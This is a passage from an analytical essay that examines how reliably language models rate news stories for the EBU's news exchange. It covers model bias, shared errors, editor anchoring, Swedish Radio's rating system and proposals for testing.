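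The evidence does not fully support that claim. The address test shows that a model can rate an outlet from memory, but a model given the homepage may still use it. An experienced editor could also rate Reuters from its address, and nobody would call that an illusion of knowledge. The keywords show which words are associated with a verdict, but not what caused it.

In a second experiment, 50 people and a set of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents then favoured transparency about ownership, while people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

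These results do not show that the people judged better. On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups rated, the people's verdicts had no clear relation to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable outlet but also rejected many reliable ones. Professional fact-checkers also check who owns a site. Because the participants were not experts, the experiment provides little evidence about how a model's reasoning differs from an editor's.

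### When the right score is enough

A newsroom that only needs good scores can often reasonably ignore how a model produces them. Editors use shortcuts too, and a shortcut that works on nearly every story saves time. But this assumes that future stories will resemble the ones in the test, and that assumption fails in at least three situations.

One is an outlet the model doesn't know. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites from their addresses alone. Five mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has a similar address. Larger models more often declined to rate sites they didn't know. But when models did rate little-known sites, their agreement with experts was not clearly worse than for famous ones.

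A model that agrees with editors for the wrong reasons may also misjudge unusual stories. In-depth reporting usually includes named experts and sourced figures, so a model that counts them will usually be right. But it could give a low score to a reporter's diary of a year in a care home, which contains neither. A random sample of 30 articles may not include such a story.

The shortcut can also fail once writers learn what it is. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets reduced the F1 of leading detectors by up to 38%. Public broadcasters have little reason to publish fake news, but they want other members to republish their stories. A producer who knew the PSA's rubric could add a short quotation from a Roma resident to a report on road repairs. The report might gain a point or two for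 diversity without being more useful to Roma readers.

### Models that agree with one another

Yang and Menczer's results suggest that models often rely on the same shortcuts, so comparing several models would expose fewer errors than if their shortcuts differed. The nine models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with expert ratings combined from six existing sets. An earlier version of the paper, Yang and Menczer (2024), reported 0.81 and 0.59 for eight models.

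If two models had nothing in common except their agreement with the experts, their ratings would correlate at about 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25. The actual correlation is 0.79, so the models share a great deal that the experts do not. Errors in the experts' ratings probably explain little of this, because the six sets were highly consistent. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models learned similar descriptions of outlets from similar training data.

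The models also share a political lean. Compared with the experts, seven of the nine gave significantly more credit to left-leaning American outlets than to right-leaning ones. When told they were Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets instead. Loru and colleagues also found that models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets. They attribute this to training data in which extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together, rather than to a partisan preference. Whatever the cause, a conservative newspaper could still lose its place on a page.

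In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three models about 27 American and 20 German outlets, in English and German, and compared the answers with expert ratings and public surveys. The models agreed closely with the experts, but less closely and less consistently with the public. On American outlets, all three were closest to the views of the centre-left, but they shared no such pattern on German outlets.

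The sample may explain some of the difference from Yang and Menczer's result. Outlets that appear in national surveys tend to be well known, while Yang and Menczer's list included thousands of obscure sites. The models' training data may also have included the experts' ratings. GPT-oss 120B named a ratings organisation in 1.8% of its explanations, and a model can use a rating without naming its source.

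The EBU study has an advantage here because the models it tested are unlikely to have memorised the editors' scores. The scores were new, and the models are older than the paper. The models could still have learned the broadcasters' reputations from their training data.

### Stories that models favour or distrust

A model could also rely on shortcuts other than reputation. In *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models*, Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to act as a newspaper's assignment editor. Each time, they gave a model 20 invented missing-person cases and asked it to pick the few that most deserved coverage. They assigned race and gender to the cases at random.

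Nearly all the models chose people labelled "Black" more often than people labelled "white", and GPT-4o chose them about twice as often. Researchers have documented the reverse in American news, where missing white women get far more attention. When only a name indicated the person's race, most of the difference disappeared.

Some editors would welcome a preference that offsets decades of neglect, and the PSA's diversity value has a similar aim. But the preference depended on a word, so a missing person's family gains nothing from it if the reporter leaves that word out. The finding also fits Mel and Noir's suggestion that models miss diversity that a text only implies. A model and a panel could agree on every article that uses the word "Roma" but disagree about one that describes a Roma neighbourhood without it.

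Lai found a different kind of skew when four models judged whether real articles from a collection of celebrity news were real or fake. The table shows how often the two models with a clear skew labeled a real article fake.

| Model | Real entertainment stories called fake | Real hard news called fake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and treated the two kinds of story alike, so the skew is not inevitable.

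Emotional writing seemed a likely cause, so Lai had a model rewrite 50 of the entertainment stories in the style of hard news and ran the test again. DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 10% of them fake both before and after the rewrite. The share GPT-5.2 labeled fake rose from 22% to 32%. With only 50 stories these figures are rough, but they give no sign that a plainer style helps.

The models may have learned that celebrity stories are more often false. Such a rule can be right on average but unfair to a true story, and a feature about a Sami pop singer might score too low under the PSA for a similar reason. Researchers could check for this by comparing the models' scores with the editors' separately for culture, politics and sport.

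### Changing only the name

The most direct way to test whether an outlet's name affects an article's score is to change the name and keep the text the same. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) did this with news about 3,855 events. For each event, a model chose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers sometimes hid the outlets' names, sometimes showed them, and sometimes attached them to the wrong articles.

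Changing the outlet names on articles noticeably changed which ones the models chose. They favoured right-leaning articles more when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Larger models generally had stronger source preferences than smaller ones from the same company. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

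The twelve models included Mistral NeMo, one of the two that shared four top articles with the EBU's editors. This is a good reason to test whether reputation produced Mistral NeMo's result in the EBU study. It may not have, because the model scored one article at a time there and had a rubric.

An author's stated nationality can also affect a model's ratings. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics. The models saw each statement without an author and under nine attributions, which produced 192,000 ratings. Agreement fell for all four models when a statement was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's model, which is Chinese, had the largest average drop, about 6 points out of 100. On international politics, its agreement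 fell by about 24 points. These ratings measured agreement with an opinion, so the effect on a score for depth could be much smaller.

Newer models still have this sensitivity. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon mark the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Chen". Average effects were small, mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but effects on single documents were larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average mark for one text varied by 0.85 points depending on the filename, while the gap between the documents it rated best and worst was 1.9 points.

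The direction of the effect also changed between documents. Gemini 4 Argon marked one text 0.24 points higher when it came "from Chen" instead of "from Sergey", and another 0.35 points lower. The difference averaged only 0.05 points across all four documents, so checking averages alone would have revealed almost nothing. Popov used few documents, none of them news, and had to put the filename in the prompt itself. The effects were different in a small trial with uploaded files.

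*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) separates the effect of a text's stated author from that of its real author, using texts matched for quality. The displayed label significantly changed scores on every criterion the models judged, while the real author made no significant difference.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that information about the source biased people's judgements of fallacies more than it biased models'. If editors and a model both favoured famous broadcasters, this shared bias would raise their agreement and so improve the model's test result.

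### Shared error and random error

Averaging removes some kinds of error and leaves others. For the average of k raters, the expected squared error is

squared error = shared error² + individual error variance / k

If individual editors' errors are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 20 editors would typically be off by about 0.22 points. If all 20 also underrated stories about poverty by 0.5 points, adding more editors with the same bias would not reduce that error.

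Averaging repeated ratings from a single model does not remove its consistent biases. If the model underrates stories about poverty by 0.5 points, averaging ten runs reduces the variation between runs but leaves the 0.5-point error. In a newsroom with several editors, a story that one editor undervalues may appeal to another, but a single model with this bias would underrate all such stories.

Using several models helps only if their errors differ. The correlation between the average of k models and the experts is

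r(average) = k × r / √(k + k(k − 1) × m)

where r is each model's correlation with the experts and m is the models' correlation with one another. Yang and Menczer's figures are r = 0.50 and m = 0.79.

| Ratings used | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| One model | 0.50 |
| Average of nine models, m = 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Average of any number of models, m = 0.79 | At most 0.56 |
| Average of nine models sharing only their agreement with experts, m = 0.25 | 0.87 |

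*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a similar limit for ratings of health answers, where combining models brought only small gains. A vote among the EBU's eight models would have the same limit.

Errors that affect all stories equally can be easy to correct. In the health study, GPT-5 was much harsher than people and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient. If a model is uniformly harsh, a newsroom can lower its threshold. Errors that affect only one kind of story are worse because they change how stories rank, and they may barely lower overall agreement if that kind of story is rare.

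Editors also share errors, so a model fitted to the mean rating of a panel drawn entirely from public broadcasters would reproduce that panel's blind spots.

### Whether written reasons can be trusted

The PSA asks for a justification before the score, and an editor can sometimes spot a bad reason by reading it. Germani and Spitale describe a statement supporting Taiwan's independence that DeepSeek's model rated 85 out of 100 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". The model's written reasoning included the expectation that a Chinese author would support the One-China principle, so anyone who read it would have seen the problem.

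Lai read the models' explanations for calling 85 real entertainment stories fake. About two thirds of them treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, entertainment journalism as a weaker kind of reporting, or both. The rest showed no clear sign of either.

Explanations can also mislead. Khan and colleagues compared models' stated source preferences with the sources the models chose when the articles were otherwise equivalent. The two matched well for some models and poorly for others. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to prefer news sources with fewer followers on X, but its choices gave more weight to those with more. Khan and colleagues advise testing models under conditions close to real use instead of relying on stated preferences.

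For the PSA, a justification is best treated as a claim to test. If the model's justification attributes a point for diversity in the Sami article to a mother's testimony, an editor can delete the testimony and run the prompt again. If the justification is correct, the score should fall by one. If it stays at 3, the testimony was probably not the reason for the point, even if the explanation sounded sensible.

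### Checks that alter the text

The EBU could apply the same idea to all 30 articles without asking its editors for new scores.

| Change to the article | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Remove the outlet's name | Stay the same |
| Replace the reporter's name with another | Stay the same |
| Replace "Roma" with details that make the community clear | Stay the same or nearly so |
| Delete the personal testimony | Lose one point for diversity |
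| Add a brief quotation from a minority resident to a budget report | Gain at most one point for diversity |
| Use the original language instead of the English translation | Stay the same |

Removing bylines needs some care, because the PSA's guide for models awards certain points only to articles with a named reporter. Swapping one name for another is a fairer test for in-depth analysis and cross-border relevance, but removing the byline is fine for the other two values.

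The translation check would test whether the English versions lost something the editors' own audiences would notice, such as the language that Ticino's farmers speak. A difference in ratings could also arise because the model handles Italian less well than English. An editor who knows both languages could compare the texts and decide which explanation is more likely.

The EBU should run each version several times, because otherwise it could mistake random changes between runs for an effect of the byline. When Lai repeated the same prompt on 249 real stories that DeepSeek-V3.2 had called fake, the model changed its verdict on 94 of them, although Lai had chosen the setting meant to minimise such variation. The EBU should also look at the change for each article, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average, as they did in Popov's experiment.

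Rating two versions of 30 articles on four values, ten times each, would take 2,400 prompts. Popov's 10,944 prompts cost about $36. Each PSA prompt would cost more because the model also writes a justification, but the total would still be small.

If a check fails, rewording the prompt may or may not help. In Lai's study, telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected 77 of 155 errors, though some of those verdicts might have changed on another run anyway. The same wording corrected only three of GPT-5.2's 33 errors and introduced seven new ones. Hiding outlets' names is more dependable when the value can be judged without them, because a model has to identify a broadcaster to favour it. The model may still recognise an outlet from the style or the places mentioned, so the EBU could ask it to guess the outlet from the edited text and check how often it is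 right.

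## What changes when the ratings sort thousands of stories a day?

The models in the EBU study rated 30 articles, but in use the PSA rates every article in the Digital News Hub, the exchange's shared database. Editors' corrections to the scores are supposed to improve the system over time, though YEP News gives no details of how.

The EBU chose YEP News for the PSA's first application. The site's launch announcement, EBU's *YEP News* (2025), describes AI working "alongside human oversight", and the site calls the preselection of its stories a test.

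It is unclear how far that test has gone, and the EBU does not appear to have published any results from it. In May 2026, the EBU was still presenting the PSA to members as an idea. Two months later, Papadopoulos named two AI tools that support the exchange, EuroVox and the recommendation tool PEACH, but not the PSA. The paper is short, so the omission doesn't prove that the EBU has dropped the PSA. Readers should at least be able to see when an algorithm was involved, because the EBU promises to mark such stories "Selected with the help of Artificial Intelligence".

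The stories may also change. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which sets a standard for certifying news organisations' editorial processes, has announced that certified newsrooms in the European Union will be able to share their stories through YEP News. The 30 test articles came from the exchange's existing members, mostly public broadcasters. A model that is good at rating their work may do worse on a local newspaper with a different style.

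### From five in 30 to 40 in 2,000

The editors' top five made up 17% of the articles in the test. Jiménez and López Garrido report that in 2024 editors selected 41 of about 2,000 stories a day, or 2%. The top 17% of a day's stories would be about 333 articles, far more than the exchange uses.

If 2% of stories are worth selecting, a random sample of 30 contains 0.6 of them on average and has a 55% chance of containing none. The five articles that editors rated highest may therefore have been the best of an ordinary batch. Editors' daily choices also depend on factors other than quality, because each editor picks stories for a national audience and copyright limits what they can republish.

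A model and editors usually agree on a smaller share of the top stories as selection becomes stricter. Suppose the model's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the editors', which would be excellent, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The model and the editors would share about 73% of their choices when picking the top sixth of stories, but about 58% when picking the top 2%.

The rarity of good stories also affects what share of a model's suggestions are right. Suppose 40 of 2,000 stories deserve selection, and a model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would make 36 correct suggestions and 98 wrong ones, so about 27% of its suggestions would be right.

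| | Deserve selection | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 36 | 98 | 134 |
| Model rejects | 4 | 1,862 | 1,866 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Only 36 of the 134 flagged stories are right, or 27%. The general formula is

share of flagged stories that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of stories that deserve selection, s is the share of those that the model catches, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. If one story in six deserved selection, as in a top-five test, the same model would be right 78% of the time.

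Because so few of the stories are good, reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct flags from 27% to about 65%. A test on 30 articles is too small to distinguish these two rates. Even if a model made no false alarms on the 25 articles outside the editors' top five, its true rate could be as high as 11%, or about 220 false alarms a day.

The result also depends on how the EBU combines the four scores. If a story needed a high score on only one value, and each value wrongly flagged 5% of stories independently of the others, the combined false alarm rate would be 18.5%, or about 360 stories a day. Mel and Noir leave the use of thresholds in recommendation systems to future research.

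### A first filter and automatic publication

The model in the example would be quite a good first filter. At two minutes per story, editors would need four and a half hours to read the 134 flagged stories, compared with 67 hours for all 2,000. Rejecting three out of four flagged stories would be tedious but manageable for a team.

The drawback is that four good stories a day go unseen. One of them might resemble a March 2024 Swedish Radio story in Jiménez and López Garrido's slides, which had only 440 views at home but another 2,979 after five other broadcasters republished it.

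With four missed stories among 1,866 rejected ones, an editor checking a random sample would have to read about 470 to find one, which would take more than 15 hours. The EBU could instead run the PSA in the background for a month while editors chose stories as before, without seeing the scores or rating anything extra. At 41 selections a day, editors would choose about 1,200 stories. The EBU could then count how many of these the PSA would have rejected and, if the share was near 10%, estimate it to within about two percentage points.

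If a service used the ratings to publish stories automatically, editors would not have chosen 73% of the stories on its page. The damage would be limited, because a broadcaster's own editors would still have approved the stories, so readers would mostly get a dull page rather than a false one. But a service that promises a careful selection could hardly publish this way.

Publishing only the 40 highest-scoring stories would help, but many of the 2,000 stories would tie because a model's averages move in steps of 0.25. Perhaps 25 stories would average 3.5 or more and another 45 would average 3.25. The last 15 stories to publish would then have to come from those 45, chosen on some basis other than editorial value.

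### What a page needs besides good stories

A list of excellent stories can still be a poor selection if several cover the same event. Suppose three broadcasters publish strong analyses of a flood in Spain. The PSA would rate each one highly because it rates each story separately, and all three could end up at the top of the page.

A common remedy is to choose stories one at a time and lower the scores of those that repeat what is already on the page. In this invented example, a story loses one point for each earlier story about the same event.

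| Story | Average score | Position by score | Position with the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, Spanish broadcaster | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Flood, Portuguese broadcaster | 4.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Flood, French broadcaster | 4.25 | 3 | 5 |
| Care homes in Ireland | 3.75 | 4 | 2 |
| Heating scheme in Denmark | 3.5 | 5 | 3 |

The size of the deduction is an editorial choice. A second report on the flood might be valuable if it explained how Portugal had prepared for similar weather, and one purpose of the exchange is to show how different countries cover the same event.

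Balance is harder to score by deducting points from a story. A month of highly rated stories about migration could all come from countries where migrants arrive and none from the countries they left. Each story would be fair on its own, so its score would not reveal the gap. An editor looking back over the month might notice it.

The PSA's scores also don't account for time. An analysis published the day before an election keeps its score after the result is known, although few people would still want to read it. Aftenposten's formula therefore gives recency a quarter of the weight.

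YEP News has rules that address some of these problems. Under A European Perspective's editorial framework, the site groups stories by theme and orders them by date by default. It gives prominence to stories that a person has judged to have editorial value and whose translation a person has checked. Broadcasters can rearrange the page for readers in their own countries. The PSA is one of several automatic selection tools, along with topic and source filters and the Constructive News Algorithm.

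These rules reduce the direct influence of the PSA's score but not its indirect influence. If editors mostly open stories with high scores, they will check the translations of those stories, and the checked stories then get the prominent places.

Comparing whole pages would test this better than collecting more article ratings. The EBU could show editors two pages of 20 stories from the same day, one chosen by colleagues and one by the PSA, without saying which was which, and ask which page they would publish. Thirty days of such pairs would show whether the PSA can select stories for a page, in addition to scoring individual articles.

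### Swedish Radio's editors and their ratings

Swedish Radio has sorted its news by editorial value since 2020, using ratings from editors instead of a language model. Its experience shows how placing stories by score affects a newsroom, separately from whether a model can score them correctly.

Reporters file audio clips of one or two minutes. Before publication, an experienced editor gives each clip three ratings, which Zachrison describes as follows:

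| Rating | What the editor decides |
|---|---|
| Size of the story | Extraordinary if it dominates the day; large for exclusives and important news that concerns many people; standard for new and relevant information; light for a softer or narrower story |
| Public service values | How far the clip covers neglected places or communities, includes the voices of people affected, comes from the scene, conveys strong emotions, tells its story well in sound, and grew out of contact with listeners |
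| Life span | Short for news that dates quickly, such as traffic; long for investigations and analysis; standard for the rest |

The system combines each clip's ratings into a number that determines the clip's place in playlists and on websites. A large story that meets the values well might start with 25 points. The number starts falling when the clip is published, so a new clip with average ratings can overtake the older story within a couple of hours. The PSA's scores do not adjust for freshness automatically.

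Before this, editors ordered the clips by hand, and Swedish Radio had around 40 news playlists and websites to keep up to date. Its 26 local newsrooms began using the algorithm to order their lists in September 2020, after a trial. Zachrison, then the broadcaster's head of digital news development, reports that this saves "a significant amount of time" but gives no figure. Editors must spend some of that time rating clips. If each rating takes 20 seconds, the clips Swedish Radio later produced, about 360 a day, would take editors two hours a day to rate.

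The local newsrooms rated most clips "standard". When nearly all clips have the same ratings, the playlist sorts them by age and becomes little more than a list of the latest news. The PSA could have the same problem with diversity and the forward-looking value, where most of the models in the EBU study gave 0 more often than any other score. A newsroom could give editors a quota, such as one "large" story in ten, but on a quiet day they would have to overrate some stories to meet it.

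### How ratings change the work of reporters

The ratings also affected what reporters produced. According to Zachrison, reporters left the office more often, and editors began to discuss why an investigation that had taken months was rated only "standard" and what might make it "large". The broadcaster's managers welcomed both changes.

*From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (Rolandsson, 2026), an outside researcher's ethnography of Swedish Radio between 2018 and 2023, found a similar shift. After Swedish Radio introduced the system, reporters spent less time at their desks and used sound more creatively to convey a sense of place and presence.

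Rolandsson attributes the change more to the categories and the ratings data than to the sorting itself. The categories defined good radio for reporters, and the ratings gave managers a steady flow of data they could use to audit the work and intervene. If that is right, Swedish Radio might have seen much of the same change if it had collected the ratings but never used them to order a playlist.

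This could be good for listeners, who would hear more from the places where news happens. But a rating system rewards some kinds of journalism more than others. A reporter who uncovers a fraud by spending three weeks reading company accounts has no scene to report from and little sound to record, so the resulting clip might do poorly on several of the public service values.

The EBU may want similar effects. Jiménez and López Garrido say one planned benefit of the PSA is a tool to help journalists make sure their stories include key aspects of its objectives. A reporter who learns that testimony earns a point for diversity might interview someone or paste in a quotation. At Swedish Radio, the editor who rates a story often knows how the reporter got it, whereas the PSA's rating is based only on the text.

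Such a tool would also make the 30-article test outdated. Once reporters write with the rubric in mind, more stories will contain its five features, and editors will learn less from a high score.

### Editors who have already seen the score

Swedish Radio's editors rate stories without seeing a model's score, whereas an editor using the PSA sees the score first. That score can pull the editor's own rating toward it, an effect psychologists call "anchoring", which can affect experts as well as beginners. Mel and Noir's test avoided anchoring because the editors and the models worked separately, but this also means the test cannot show how editors behave in daily use.

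Anchoring can make a model look better than it is. Suppose editors would clearly disagree with the model on 30 of 100 stories if they scored them independently, but correct only 15 of its scores when they see them first. The system's records would then show that editors accepted 85% of the scores, although they would have agreed with only 70% on their own.

The EBU could measure how much seeing the model's score influences editors by hiding it for a random tenth of the stories until the editor has given a score. If editors differ from the model by 1.1 points on average when its score is hidden and by 0.6 when they see it, the half-point difference is the effect of seeing it. Some of that effect may be improvement, because editors can learn of a source they overlooked by reading the model's reasons. A second group of editors could read the stories where the two conditions differ most and decide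 which score was better.

Corrections will also be skewed because editors mostly open stories with high scores, so they will find many that the model overrated and few that it underrated. If the EBU uses these corrections to adjust the PSA, the system will become stricter but no better at identifying the stories it underrates. If a report on homelessness wrongly scores 1 for diversity, for example, probably no editor will open it and correct the score. Mixing a few low-scoring stories into what editors see each day would help them find some of these errors.

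### The cost of human checking

Public broadcasters often answer such worries by promising that a person will check the result. In November 2026, Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations what this checking requires (*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, 2026). Trattner directs a research centre that two of them help to fund, and was preparing a grant application with the third.

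VG, Norway's largest newspaper, has a model suggest headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks each suggestion before a journalist sees it. In October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. The journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

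None of the organisations had measured how long checking takes. At the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende, AI writes a short version of each finished story. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimated that the reporter needs between a few seconds and two minutes to check it, and an editor another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. Vold guessed that about one in ten of the AI versions needs a correction.

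According to Trattner, checking a summary takes little effort for the person who wrote the story, because that person already knows what the summary should contain. An editor who checks a PSA score usually hasn't read the story. To judge whether a Latvian report deserves a 4 for in-depth analysis, an editor in Lisbon has to read it, which is the work the PSA was meant to save. The written justification can shorten the check if it quotes the relevant passages, but it cannot show what the model overlooked.

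The original broadcaster could do the check more easily. A reporter in Riga could confirm in seconds that the story names two sources and includes original reporting. But the reporter would benefit from a high score, so the EBU would need to inspect a sample.

A second model could also reject poorly justified scores before an editor sees them, as one does at VG. It would catch careless errors, such as a point given for a quotation that isn't in the article, but would be less likely to catch errors that both models tend to make.

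In a review for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, Dungee (2026) finds that little research on AI in journalism covers how news organisations should evaluate their tools. In a note to the review, the centre's director, Amy Mitchell, suggests that researchers study how well human review and correction work. She also argues that the right tool depends on how staff will use its output, even when two tasks look alike. For the PSA, that means the best model for ranking stories might not be the best one for rejecting them.

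### Replacing the model

The EBU will probably have to change the PSA's model from time to time, because better models appear and companies withdraw old ones. YEP News lists the freedom to change technology among the PSA's advantages. But editors get used to what a score of 4 means, and a new model may use the scale differently.

A small change in how generously a model scores stories can have a large effect on how many pass a strict threshold. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and 40 of 2,000 stories pass. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread.

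| Change in the new model's scores | Stories above the same threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Higher by a quarter of a standard deviation | 71 |
| Higher by half a standard deviation | 120 |

Editors would notice if their list tripled in length. They would be less likely to notice if a stricter model cut it from 40 stories to 20, especially on a slow news day. Resetting the threshold so that the new model also selects 40 stories solves this part of the problem.

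A new model can choose different stories even if its scores correlate highly with the old model's. With a correlation of 0.9, the two models' lists of 40 stories would share about 23 and differ on the other 17. The new choices might be better or worse, and comparing them with the old model's cannot show which.

The EBU could run both models on the same stories for a week before switching. Editors would need to read only the stories that one model selected and the other did not, about 34 a day, which would take a little over an hour. They should not know which model chose which story. The original 30 articles would be a quick check for obvious faults, but they are too few to show whether the new model finds rare stories better. The articles and their ratings are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

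The EBU could also avoid some forced model changes by using Qwen 72B or Mistral NeMo, the two models with the largest top-five overlap in the study. Both have downloadable weights, so the EBU could keep running the same version indefinitely. The scores would then stay comparable from year to year, but the PSA would fall further behind the best models.

In a note in the CNTI review, Mitchell lists how to adapt evaluation to model updates as an open question. The PSA could reasonably treat a changed model or prompt as a new system that has to pass the same tests as the old one.

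### Whether readers benefit

According to News Xchange's account of the exchange's early years, the PSA is based on the premise that audiences will engage more with high-scoring stories and trust them more. There is little evidence for this.

Swedish Radio has the most relevant figures. In The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?*, Zachrison describes an analysis of 32,600 clips, about three months of output. Clips that rated highly on both news value and public service values had 30% to 40% more listeners.

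The ratings move a clip to the top of the playlist, where more people hear it whatever its quality, and big news attracts listeners even when the reporting is ordinary. The qualities being rated may therefore not be why people listened. A better test would compare clips with equally big news and the same playlist position but different ratings for public service values. Randomly moving a few clips up or down would be an even better test.

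The EBU cites audience surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which 90% of respondents were interested in reading the exchange's news. The surveys predate YEP News, so they measure interest in stories from other countries, not in the stories the PSA selects. Each YEP News article also has a feedback form, but the readers who fill it in are unlikely to be typical.

The best evidence that a model's ratings can affect people comes from social media. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. It moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and up in others'. Seeing fewer of them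 made people feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount.

The experiment shows that re-ranking by a model's ratings can change readers' attitudes, and that researchers can test this without the platform's help. But it is weak evidence about the size of any benefit from the PSA. Hostile posts are obviously linked to feelings about political opponents, while nobody has shown what a few more in-depth articles would change. The participants also used their feeds regularly, whereas someone might visit YEP News once a month.

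The EBU could run a similar experiment on its own site, randomly showing visitors a page chosen by editors, a page chosen by the PSA, or the latest stories. News Xchange reports seven million reads from more than 350 million displays of the exchange's headlines, so roughly 2% of displays led to a read. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% would take about 80,000 displays per version, and more if the same people visited repeatedly.

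Clicks would test only the first half of the premise. To measure trust, the EBU would have to survey visitors before and after several weeks of use. It could also ask them factual questions about events in other countries, since the exchange's stated purpose is to help Europeans understand one another. The audience research that A European Perspective planned in 2024 is about how much people value transparency, so it would not show whether they learned anything from the stories.
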